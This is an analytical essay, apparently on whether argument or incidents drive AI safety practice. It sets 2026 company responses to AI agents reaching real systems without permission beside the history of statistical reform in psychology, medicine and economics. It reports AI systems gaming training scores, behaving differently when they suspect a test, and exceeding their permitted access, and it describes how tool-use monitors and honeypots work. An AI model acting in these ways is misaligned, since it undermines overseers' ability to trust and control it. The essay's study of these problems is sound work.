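In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real computer systems without permission. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August, involving Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe what the companies changed. Anthropic also lists changes it made earlier in the year. In the table, a training environment is a task in which a model acts and receives a score.

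| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason the company gives |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of a model's training | The model was finding ways to raise its score without doing the task |
| April | Anthropic freezes all changes to its training environments for about a month | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could fix them |
| From early April | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
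| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | The incident, and signs that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| By 31 August | Anthropic pauses outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and its riskier training for several weeks | The incidents |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |

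The incidents changed daily work in ways that arguments rarely do. OpenAI previously monitored only some of the training and testing in which models used tools. For models above a certain capability, it now requires monitoring of all evaluations and all score-based training that involve tools. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word, and other AI systems investigate anything suspicious. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are alerted and must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, so a team with a fixed budget could do about a sixth less testing.

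Anthropic gave its outside testers new instructions to have the model look for weaknesses in its sealed environment before each series of tests, and then try to escape under close supervision. Testers should also confirm that the problem they set has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task will often look for another way to complete it. Testing under these practices had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the pauses in training gave it time to install live monitoring and strengthen the environments.

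Both companies said they planned more outside scrutiny. On 18 August OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations, and on 31 August Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR. METR later tested Claude Opus 5.5, but for a different purpose.

Defenders of the results-first view can point above all to Anthropic's admission that it already knew about the faults behind the incident. Its preliminary investigation blamed motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep a convenient belief, and a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, yet only the incident led it to pause anything. In a later assessment, it concedes that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and says that it has added tests aimed at these behaviours, including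 one that gives the model a problem it cannot solve within its permitted limits.

The rest of the timeline fits the view less well. Axios lists the engineers' move alongside the pauses, which could suggest that the incidents caused it, but Gizmodo and Anthropic both date its start to early April. Anthropic says its security team had seen where the use of AI agents was heading, so this change followed a forecast. The training changes in February and April did follow results, but these were faults the company had found in its own work, and they harmed no one outside it. One of the two causes of OpenAI's pause was its own safety framework, which had set a threshold for critical hacking ability in advance. Astra seemed to be approaching that threshold. This supports the rules view as much as the results-first view.

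### Whether commercial incentives drive both practice and argument

A more cynical version of the results-first view is that results matter only when someone has a reason to act on them. On this view, money, status and competition determine both what researchers do and which arguments they find convincing.

Richard Ngo, who criticised Google DeepMind's new interpretability method, makes this case in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He describes what became of scalable oversight, a theoretical programme that looked for ways people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Its three main proposals, from around 2018, came from Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike. According to Ngo, the engineering that followed had little to do with the theory. The researchers mostly developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people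 compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

This technique helped make chatbots useful. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a model trained this way over one more than 100 times larger that was trained only on example answers. Ngo objects that someone who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work. He also describes WebGPT, a system for browsing the internet and a direct predecessor of ChatGPT. One argument at the time for treating it as alignment research was that a model able to look things up would be more honest.

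Researchers also argued that faster progress now could make AI safer, because it would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Ngo thinks this argument is too flexible to guide anyone. Someone who wants to improve algorithms can assume that a shortage of chips will limit progress, while someone who wants to build more chips can assume that something else will. An argument that can justify whatever its user already wanted to do probably did not cause the decision.

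Where AI safety researchers work makes this plausible. One forum commenter estimates that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at the leading AI companies, and believes that this strongly affects how hard people in the field think alignment is. The commenter does not explain the estimate, and weighting people by talent requires a judgment about whose work is good. But even if the estimate is imprecise, a researcher whose salary, shares and colleagues depend on a company has reasons to prefer arguments that let her stay there.

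Incentives can also work by selection. A researcher who replied to Ngo recalled that in early 2023 his group thought of several ways to make language models more capable, but kept them private and continued working on theory. He wrote that nobody gives a group credit for a step it did not take, and that his group had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding later improved. He thinks most people in this position come to believe that the profitable choice is harmless or even helpful, rather than knowingly choosing money over safety.

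Ngo's account warrants caution. He infers the motives of former colleagues, partly from memory, and after publishing he withdrew an accusation against Amodei in light of further evidence. He says openly that prestige was a large part of why he himself joined OpenAI. Christiano disputes the importance of human feedback to ChatGPT and thinks training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

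A larger problem is that incentives can seem to explain any decision. If a company speeds up, one can say it wants revenue, and if it pauses, that it wants to protect its reputation. A fair test needs a case where a company had little to gain. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Haiku 4.5's results comes close. Models that recognise these tests rarely misbehave in them, so the company was probably giving up flattering results. The three days of training that it discarded in February are a weaker example, because customers do not want a model that games its tasks either. Both cases are much smaller than the decisions that Ngo describes, such as whether to build larger models. Incentives may determine the large choices and leave researchers some freedom in how they test and report.

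### What a score of 0% means without the concept

Someone who thinks that debates matter can reply that researchers have to interpret a result. Evaluators saw a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score because earlier debates had introduced them to the idea that a model might behave well only when it is being tested.

Suppose a team has never come across this idea, and its new model misbehaves in none of 100 honeypots. If the true rate of misbehavior were 3%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team concludes that the true rate is probably below 3% and moves on to the next test.

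A team that knows the idea looks at the same 100 responses and notices that the model suspected a test in more than 80 of them. It discards those responses as uninformative about real use, which leaves fewer than 20. If the true rate were 14%, the chance of seeing no cases in 20 responses would be 0.86²⁰, which is also about 5%, so this team can rule out only rates above roughly 14%. The highest rate that Lindsey's team found, 8–9%, is well within the range this team still considers possible, but far outside what the team without the concept considered likely. Only the team that knows the idea has a reason to run an experiment that suppresses the model's awareness of being tested.

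The concept was also available outside alignment theory, which weakens the reply. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An engineer who remembered that scandal could have worried about Claude Sonnet 4.5 without having read any alignment theory, especially since the model wrote in plain English that it suspected it was being tested.

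The AI debate contributed more to the search for suspicions that a model does not state. In the example with the incriminating files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files and said nothing about a test, but it deleted them once the researchers suppressed a pattern associated with testing. A team that relied on the model's remarks would have counted the refusal as genuine. The 2019 argument is a reason to look beyond such remarks, because a system that was pretending would have no reason to say so.

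An idea that theorists had illustrated with a robot on a grid affected how OpenAI reported a similar figure in September 2026. Astra never failed a new honeypot test that the company had built after its incident, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed it 56% of the time with its safeguards off. OpenAI expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publication, according to the card's change log. It warned that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting, and that readers should take its findings on evaluation awareness into account.

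The incidents of that summer also exposed a gap in the 2019 argument, in which a system behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have explained away evidence that they had reached the real internet. If so, believing they were only in a test made them behave worse. Anthropic now asks testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, because a false statement about the test gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

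## How methodological reform reached psychology, medicine and economics

The rules view holds that debates matter once they become rules. It is hard to test in AI safety because the rules are too recent for anyone to have followed their effects for long. Psychologists and medical researchers have argued about statistics for more than half a century. Some journal editors in these fields required authors to follow one side's position, and other researchers later counted what had changed in the published articles.

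### Significance tests and their critics

Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover with a new drug and 50 of 100 without it. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the drug makes no difference. The p value is the probability of a gap at least this large if that hypothesis is true, which here is about 0.16. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one isn't. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true effect, from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Here it runs from about 4 percentage points worse than no drug to 24 points better. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real. If the drug truly adds 10 points, a study of this size has a power of about 30%.

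*Why Figures with Error Bars Should Replace p Values* (Fidler and Loftus, 2009) sets out the main complaints about significance tests. People tend to read "not significant" as "no effect", even when, as in the paper's example, the drug could be curing 24 more patients in every 100. They also mistake the p value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. And because hardly any two treatments have exactly the same effect, a significant result may mean little more than that the study was large. Fidler and Loftus recommend plotting results with confidence intervals instead, so that readers can see how uncertain the results are.

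These complaints were already old. Fidler (2006) mentions in *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* that her reference library held more than 700 works on statistical reform in psychology. Yet the tests had become more common. Psychologists used them in 81.5% of the articles in four leading journals in 1955 and 1956, and in 98% of the empirical articles in ten leading journals in 2003.

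Warnings about small samples had no more success. Jacob Cohen began writing about low power in psychology in the early 1960s. *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 44 reviews of statistical power, which found an average power of 0.24 for detecting small effects and no increase from the 1960s to the 2010s. Studies with so little power should usually find no significant effect, but other surveys found that 90% or more of main results were significant, probably because researchers left nonsignificant results unpublished or tried different analyses until one produced a significant result.

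Psychologists had a reason to ignore Cohen even if they agreed with him. Suppose a researcher can recruit 800 patients to test drugs that each truly add 10 points. If she runs one study with 400 patients in each group, its power is about 80%, so she can expect 0.8 significant results. If she runs four studies with 100 in each group, she can expect 1.2. Nosek and colleagues describe a model by Bakker and colleagues that also implies that running many small studies is the best way to get as many positive results as possible. Psychology until about 2010 therefore fits the independence view well, but researchers may have kept their old methods because of incentives, not because the debate was irrelevant to their work.

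### What editors achieved

Kenneth Rothman became an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1984. In letters asking authors for revisions, he told them to remove every reference to hypothesis tests and statistical significance. He later edited the journal *Epidemiology*, where he told authors that "we do not publish [such references] at all".

In *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think*, Fidler, Thomason and colleagues (2004) examined 594 articles from the *American Journal of Public Health* between 1982 and 2000, and 110 from *Epidemiology*. In the *American Journal of Public Health*, the share of articles that relied only on p values fell from 63% in 1982 to 6% in 1986. The share with confidence intervals rose from 10% before Rothman became an editor there to 54% in 1986. In *Epidemiology* in 2000, 94% of articles had confidence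 intervals and none had p values.

Geoffrey Loftus tried a milder reform in psychology when he edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997. He strongly encouraged authors to use figures with error bars, which show the uncertainty around each average, and to avoid significance tests. In a comparison of 696 articles from before, during and after his editorship, the share with such figures rose to 47% under Loftus and declined after he left. Almost all the articles in each period still used significance tests. A sample of 309 articles from other psychology journals showed little sign of his influence. Authors whose papers he had accepted expressed some support for the policy but also loyalty to the usual tests.

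Rothman gave orders, whereas Loftus only encouraged, but reform was also easier in medicine. Several other leading medical journals changed their policies in the mid-1980s, and an international committee of medical editors endorsed confidence intervals soon afterwards. Gardner and Altman noticed that most statistics textbooks didn't explain how to calculate the intervals, so in 1989 they published one that did, with software. By 2003, about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals reported intervals. According to Fidler, comparable textbooks for psychologists appeared only in the early 2000s. A psychologist whom Loftus persuaded in 1995 would have had little help with the calculations, and editors at other journals would probably still have expected p values.

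Medical researchers originally adopted significance tests for practical reasons. In the 1950s doctors had to decide how well many new antibiotics and steroids worked, and reformers wanted a faster and more objective way to judge them than the opinions of individual physicians. Significance tests helped with these decisions, and the share of articles using them in three leading medical journals rose from 18% in 1950 to 51% in 1970.

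Psychology's professional bodies relied mostly on advice. In 1999, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) published guidelines that recommended confidence intervals. Cumming and colleagues then surveyed ten leading journals. Between 1998 and 2005–2006, the share of articles with confidence intervals rose from 4% to 11%, and the share with error bars in a figure rose from 11% to 38%, according to *The statistical recommendations of the American Psychological Association Publication Manual*, a 2011 article that Cumming co-wrote. *Statistical Reform in Psychology*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the journals' editors agreed that reform was necessary but did not make it a priority, and that a few noted resistance from authors. In 2010, the APA's publication manual, which more than 1,000 journals use, went further and recommended that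 authors base their interpretation on estimates and intervals wherever possible. It also added checklists of what an article should contain, and machine-learning conferences later adopted checklists too.

A written policy may do little if nobody enforces it. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* (Tressoldi, Giofré and colleagues, 2013) compared articles from 2011 in several journals. It found confidence intervals in 93% of the articles in *The Lancet* but 9% of those in the *Nature* journals, and concluded that editorial policy is probably the most effective way to improve standards. But *Neuropsychology*, another journal in the sample, also required authors to follow the official recommendations, and only 9% of its articles had intervals. Some of the differences may also come from the customs of each field, since *The Lancet* publishes clinical trials and the *Nature* journals publish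 many laboratory experiments.

The Psychonomic Society, which represents experimental psychologists, issued voluntary guidelines in 2012. The society's *Are the times a-changin'?* describes a study by Peter Morris and Catherine Fritz of whether articles changed afterward. Morris and Fritz compared 2013 articles in five of the society's journals, all accepted before the guidelines came out, with articles from 2015. They did the same for a similar British journal whose society had issued no guidelines. The share of articles that used a power analysis to plan their sample size doubled in the society's journals and fell in the British one. Even in the best of the five, only a quarter of articles included such an analysis.

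Reporting of standard errors, a common measure of uncertainty, rose by 7 percentage points in the society's journals and by 16 in the British journal. Without that comparison, Morris and Fritz could easily have given the guidelines too much credit. They concluded that the guidelines had a small effect at best.

### Reporting an interval and reasoning with it

Rothman had got authors to print confidence intervals, but Fidler and colleagues found that very few referred to them when discussing their results. Kalinowski, Lai, Fidler and colleagues (2010) later reported in *Qualitative Research* that the vast majority of authors who gave intervals still wrote about whether a result was significant. Many of their discussion sections read like those of papers with p values.

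Some psychologists objected that this could be a sensible way to use intervals. Researchers often draw an interval around each group's average, and because these intervals do not directly compare the groups, an author may reasonably use them only to describe the data. The objection is weaker for public health, where researchers commonly put an interval around the comparison itself, such as how much more often smokers fall ill than non-smokers. Intervals also became more common at the *American Journal of Public Health* without authors interpreting them more. By 2011, 78% of its articles included one. Tressoldi and colleagues counted any comment on an interval as interpretation, and still found it in no more than 3% of those articles.

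Kalinowski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 330 researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine saw the results of two similar studies, presented as either p values or confidence intervals. One study had a p value of 0.02 and the other 0.22, but their results agreed closely and together gave a p value of 0.008. Researchers who saw confidence intervals were only slightly more likely to agree that the studies were consistent, scoring 0.67 points higher on a seven-point scale.

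The participants' written answers showed a much larger difference. Among people who saw intervals, 60% of those who used them to check for significance thought that the studies conflicted. Only 5% of those who looked at the size and precision of the effects made that mistake. The experimenters had devised these categories after reading the answers, so they repeated the study with 50 psychologists, and the figures were 92% and 21%. People who think about size and precision may be better at statistics, so the result does not prove that training the others would help as much. It does suggest that editors who require intervals will gain little if authors treat them as another significance test.

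Changing the software can have the same limited effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, looked at a kind of analysis for which psychologists' usual program reports confidence intervals but no p values. In the ten most recent articles it found in a leading journal, all the authors used the intervals only to decide whether there was an effect, and none discussed its size. The sample is small, but these authors used intervals without an editor's order and still treated them like p values.

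Researchers may also misunderstand confidence intervals, the proposed replacement for significance tests. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 researchers who had published in journals adjusted a figure until the difference between two averages with error bars seemed just large enough to be statistically significant, and many had severe misconceptions about what the bars meant. Fidler had mixed results with students. When 55 ecology students saw the results of a weak study as a significance test, 44% wrongly concluded that there was no effect, but only 18% did so when they saw an interval. But in another group of 180 students, only 22% could pick out the correct description of a confidence interval from a list. Fidler, who supports the reform, points out that its advocates pressed for it without first testing whether people would understand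 intervals better.

An AI evaluator could comply with a similar rule in the same way. If her company's release form required a confidence interval, she could enter "0 to 3.6%" for a model that misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios and still tell her manager that the model does not misbehave.

### Psychology since the replication crisis

Psychologists began to change their habits after 2011. Nosek and colleagues say that decades of warnings had little impact until researchers demonstrated what could go wrong. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), for example, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn used analytical choices that many psychologists considered acceptable to produce a statistically significant finding that listening to a Beatles song had made people younger. In 2015 a large collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology studies, and only a little over a third gave a significant result again.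 Such failures became known as the replication crisis.

The sequence supports the results-first view, but the old argument about methods led researchers to produce those results. Simmons and his colleagues chose an absurd conclusion to make a methodological point, and the collaboration spent years repeating other people's studies because its members already doubted the field's methods. The evidence then persuaded people who had not accepted the argument.

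Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, studied 240,355 empirical articles published from 2004 to 2024. He measured how many of their significant results only just qualified, with a p value between 0.01 and 0.05, because such results have replicated much less often. The drug example shows how this measure responds to larger samples, if the drug really adds 10 points:

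| Patients in each group | Power | Share of significant results that only just qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 58% |
| 200 | 52% | 45% |
| 400 | 81% | 25% |

Bogdan found that results had become stronger in every branch of psychology. His APS article for a wider audience, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, reports that the median study in social psychology had about 80 to 100 participants for much of the period from 2004 to 2014, and has about 250 now. In cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology, samples are 50–100% larger than a decade ago.

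Stronger p values could have other causes. Bogdan notes that questionnaire studies of personality usually give stronger results than memory experiments, in which each participant may have to complete many trials and return on another day. If psychologists moved towards easier topics, their p values would improve even if they ran each kind of study as before. The growth in sample sizes is harder to attribute to a change in topics, but it doesn't show what persuaded researchers to recruit more people.

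Earlier counts were less encouraging. Nosek and colleagues found no compelling evidence in five investigations that samples had grown between 1977 and 2017, though they wanted newer data. The blog Replication Index's *The Lost Decades in Psychological Science* analysed 121 journals and estimated that the share of significant results that would be significant again if the study were repeated exactly rose only from 71% in 2010 to 75% in 2019. These estimates include easy tests, such as checks that participants had noticed a change in the experiment, so they are probably too high for the findings that matter. Bogdan's data run five years longer, so both accounts could be right if much of the improvement came late. In that case, even a field in open crisis needed most of a decade to change its typical study.

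The ease of online recruitment is an alternative explanation for the larger samples. If a laboratory study takes an hour of a researcher's time per participant, she would need more than six full working weeks to test 250 people, but she could collect the same number of online questionnaires in a day or two. Social psychologists can use online samples more easily than researchers who study infants or patients, and sample sizes in social psychology grew the most, by a factor of two and a half to three.

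Online recruitment probably explains only part of the growth in sample sizes, because samples also grew, though by less, in fields where it is less useful. A researcher who can suddenly afford 250 participants could still divide them among several small studies and get more positive results. So many social psychologists put them into one study instead that reviewers and colleagues had probably begun to favour larger studies, or the researchers themselves felt they should run them. Online recruitment may have let psychologists afford the larger samples they had been advised to use since the 1960s.

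Rewards also changed. Articles with stronger results now receive more citations and appear more often in top journals, which before the crisis tended to publish weaker results than other journals. But researchers at the highest-ranked universities still publish the weakest p values. Bogdan attributes about two thirds of that pattern to their preference for laborious, expensive and subtle topics.

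Psychologists have been slower to share data and to preregister, which means recording a study's plan before seeing its results. Nosek and colleagues cite an audit of articles from 2014 to 2017, of which 2% shared data and 3% reported on a preregistered study. In a survey of psychologists, 44% said they had preregistered at least one study by 2017, up from about 8% in 2011. These findings can both be true, because someone who had preregistered one study out of twenty would answer yes. APS, citing 2024 research by Hardwicke and colleagues, still describes the adoption of many open practices as slow. It also cites work by Ensinck and Lakens (2025) on studies that researchers register but never make public, which leaves others unable to check whether the plan changed.

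Few psychologists were formally required to do any of this. Nosek and colleagues checked 90 psychology journals against ten standards of openness, such as requiring authors to say whether their data are available. For the typical standard, 83% of the journals had no policy that met even the lowest level. Of 1,626 academic job advertisements in psychology on a German website, 2.2% mentioned replicability or openness. Nosek and colleagues credit most of the change so far to individuals and informal groups. That counts against the rules view, although the lack of requirements could also explain why researchers have adopted open practices so slowly.

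The strategy of the Center for Open Science, which Nosek helped to found, is to ask for a requirement only after four earlier steps. It builds tools that make a new practice possible, makes them easy to use, encourages early users to make the practice normal, and persuades institutions to reward it. Nosek and colleagues expect researchers to treat a requirement as a bureaucratic burden if they lack good tools or support from their peers. Rothman's reform partly fits this account, because his authors faced a requirement before most of them shared the reasoning behind it, and they complied without adopting that reasoning.

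### What published articles leave out

All these counts come from articles or surveys, not from observing work in the laboratory. The sociologist David Peterson spent 16 months observing three laboratories that run experiments on infants and toddlers. In *The Baby Factory* (2016), he describes how babies cried, fell asleep or looked at their mothers instead of the screen, and someone had to decide which were too fussy to include. Researchers often began to check for statistical significance after testing only five or ten babies, and used what they saw to decide whether to continue, change or abandon the experiment.

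Suppose a laboratory checks its data after every 10 babies and stops as soon as the result is significant, or after 50 babies if it never is. If there is no real effect, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, rather than the 5% that the test is supposed to guarantee. The published article might report only that the researchers tested 30 babies and obtained a p value of 0.04. Readers could not tell whether the researchers had planned to test 30 babies or had stopped when the result looked good, and a confidence interval would not help them.

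Peterson describes the researchers as trying to satisfy their discipline's demand for rigour with participants they could not control, not as committing fraud. He studied only three laboratories, and many psychologists have adopted stricter habits since. But other researchers also admit to such choices. In the 14 surveys that Nosek and colleagues collected, 9–43% of respondents had at some point failed to report all of a study's outcomes, and 25–62% had selectively reported studies that worked.

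A count of published articles can therefore overstate or understate changes in practice. Authors might add intervals without changing anything in the laboratory, or stop peeking at their data without the article showing it. The comparison of Anthropic's two system cards has the same weakness, because a card leaves out the tests that staff tried and dropped.

### Trial registration as a binding rule

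Medicine went beyond changes in reporting by introducing trial registration. A clinical trial often measures several outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths. If a useless drug has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can then present a chance result as a finding. Registration prevents this by making them name the main outcome in a public database before the trial starts.

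A 1997 US law called for a database of clinical trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. From 2005, the leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that researchers had not registered at the start. A 2007 law expanded the registration requirement and made many trials report their results.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared trials from before and after this change in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other outcome, which they might have presented as the main one under the old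 system.

The timing does not prove that registration caused the drop, because ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over the same decades and left new drugs less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin found no link with industry funding and no change in how often researchers compared a treatment with a placebo instead of another active treatment, which rules out two simpler explanations. With only 55 trials and one large change over time, they could not cleanly separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Still, a fall from 57% to 8% is far larger than any effect of the psychologists' guidelines.

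Registration may have worked better than Rothman's instructions because it did not depend on changing how researchers think. An editor can check that an article includes a confidence interval, but cannot easily check that the author considered it. With registration, an editor can compare the main outcome in the article with the one in the database. If somebody makes that comparison, a researcher who still believes in picking the best result can no longer do so unnoticed.

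The history of the rule also gives the results-first view some support. Robert Simes argued for an international register of trials in 1986, and he and others worked out what a register should do long before a scandal made journal editors willing to insist on one. The editors announced their requirement in September 2004, three months after New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children.

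### Economics without a central rule

Economists changed their methods at least as much as psychologists did, without any editor or law requiring it. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer complained that hardly anyone took other people's data analyses seriously. Economists mostly studied data in which nothing had been randomly assigned, and they could often get a different answer by changing which factors they adjusted for. In 1986 Robert LaLonde tested the usual methods on a job-training programme whose effect was known from a randomised experiment, and many of the estimates were far off.

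Economists increasingly turned to quasi-experiments, situations in which a law or an accident treats similar groups differently. David Card and Alan Krueger published a famous example in 1994. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania had not. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise. The average number of full-time workers (counting two part-timers as one) went from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

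(21.03 − 20.44) − (21.17 − 23.33) = 2.75 workers per restaurant.

The estimate depends on the assumption that employment in New Jersey would otherwise have changed as it did in Pennsylvania. Critics could dispute that assumption, and the quality of the survey, without guessing which of many possible adjustments Card and Krueger had tried.

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), attribute the improvement in their field mainly to better research designs of this kind. Leamer had proposed a different remedy: systematically reporting how conclusions vary with the analyst's assumptions. Economists therefore responded to his complaint but did not make his remedy central to their work.

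One advantage of the quasi-experiment is easier to explain with Kuhn's exemplars than with rules. A student could read Card and Krueger, find another law that applied in one state but not the next, and write her own paper. The new economics gave researchers more studies to do, whereas Rothman and Loftus had asked authors to present the same studies differently. A defender of the rules view could say that economics did acquire a rule, because referees began to reject papers without a convincing design. But if every expectation among colleagues counts as a rule, the view no longer differs much from the claim that researchers do what other researchers value.

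Economists could also copy the differences-in-differences design without thinking hard about it. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan invented laws, assigned them to American states at random and looked for their effects in real data on women's wages. Because the laws were fictitious, a sound method should have found a significant effect about 5% of the time. The usual calculation found one up to 45% of the time, because it treated each year's wages in a state as independent evidence when they closely resembled the previous year's. Economists now routinely correct for this, using a single option in standard statistical software.

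## Rules and reporting standards in AI safety evaluation

The correction that economists now make with a software option fits the rules view. If that view is right, criticisms of AI safety evaluation will also change practice once a program, a form or a reviewer requires something because of them. Three criticisms have circulated long enough to check this. Critics say that many tests do not measure what their names suggest, that researchers often report scores without a margin of error, and that training should neither reward nor penalise a model's written reasoning. Only the last has become a rule that AI companies admit to breaking.

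### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what its makers say it measures. Suppose a developer measures honesty with 500 trivia questions and counts every false answer as a lie. A model that can answer more of the questions correctly will look more honest, even if it lies whenever it has something to gain.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, to find out how well researchers guard against such mistakes. A team of 29 experts assessed the 445 articles that introduced a language model benchmark or substantially changed one. Almost all had at least one weakness.

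| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Where researchers did give a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases. This was especially common in alignment benchmarks, since people disagree about what words such as "harmlessness" mean. Many researchers also used questions that were readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how well it will perform on larger ones.

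These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment. Two people assessed each of 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 articles, so the results are better evidence about language model research in general than about safety testing.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, for example, taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences.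 Terrace later found from video recordings that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

An evaluator could make the same mistake by relying on one alarming transcript. To avoid it, she could count how often the behaviour occurs, then rerun the scenario without the suspected motive. If a model copies its files to another server in 6 of 100 runs when it faces shutdown and in 5 of 100 when it does not, a wish to survive is a poor explanation for the copying.

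The criticism has led to more research on benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which cites Bean and colleagues, checks 56 of them for convergent validity (tests of the same property should give similar results) and discriminant validity (tests of different properties should not). If a model's score on one honesty benchmark predicts its score in mathematics better than its score on another honesty benchmark, the first honesty benchmark probably measures general ability.

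It is harder to find a developer or testing body that redesigned an evaluation because of these papers. Anthropic based some of its new alignment tests on real incidents rather than on the papers. METR was also rethinking its tests in early 2026, and was exploring how to test what models tend to do as well as what they can do (*Progress Report*, 2026). It saw evaluation awareness as a harder problem than running scenarios with a tool like Petri, so it was considering highly realistic simulations and ways to detect when a model is reasoning about being tested. Evaluation awareness is a problem of construct validity, but METR took it up because of how models had behaved.

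METR had a similar reason to change its study of how much AI speeds up programmers. METR randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. Some programmers declined to take part, or left out tasks, because they expected AI to make the work much faster. That left the tasks on which AI helped least, so the study probably underestimated its effect. METR concluded that the method had become unreliable and began to change it.

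The critics could influence daily practice through Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute maintains. Summerfield and his eleven co-authors work at the institute, as does one contributor to the paper by Bean and colleagues. The two papers only make recommendations, which test builders are free to ignore. But if Inspect prompted evaluators for a comparison condition whenever they created a scenario, they would have to consider one or at least dismiss the prompt.

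### Error bars

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The evaluator could have asked a different 100, and the model might then have got 76 or 85. If the questions are independent of one another, the standard error of the score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the score is 80%, plus or minus roughly 8 points. To halve that margin, the evaluator needs four times as many questions.

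A model that gets 84 questions right out of 100 may be no better than one that gets 80 right on a different set of 100, because the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question, which often gives a narrower margin.

Related questions widen the margin of error. If the 100 questions cover 20 documents, with five on each, a model that misunderstands a document may get all five wrong. In the extreme case where it always gets all five right or all five wrong, the evaluator has only 20 independent observations, and the margin grows from 8 points to about 18.

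Anthropic took the margin of error into account when it reported its election integrity result for Claude Opus 5.5, but one case does not show how common this practice is in system cards. Reporting an interval matters most when a test finds no failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3.6% after no failures in 100 scenarios and about 0.4% after none in 1,000, but a reader who sees only "0%" cannot tell the two results apart.

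### METR's correction of March 2026

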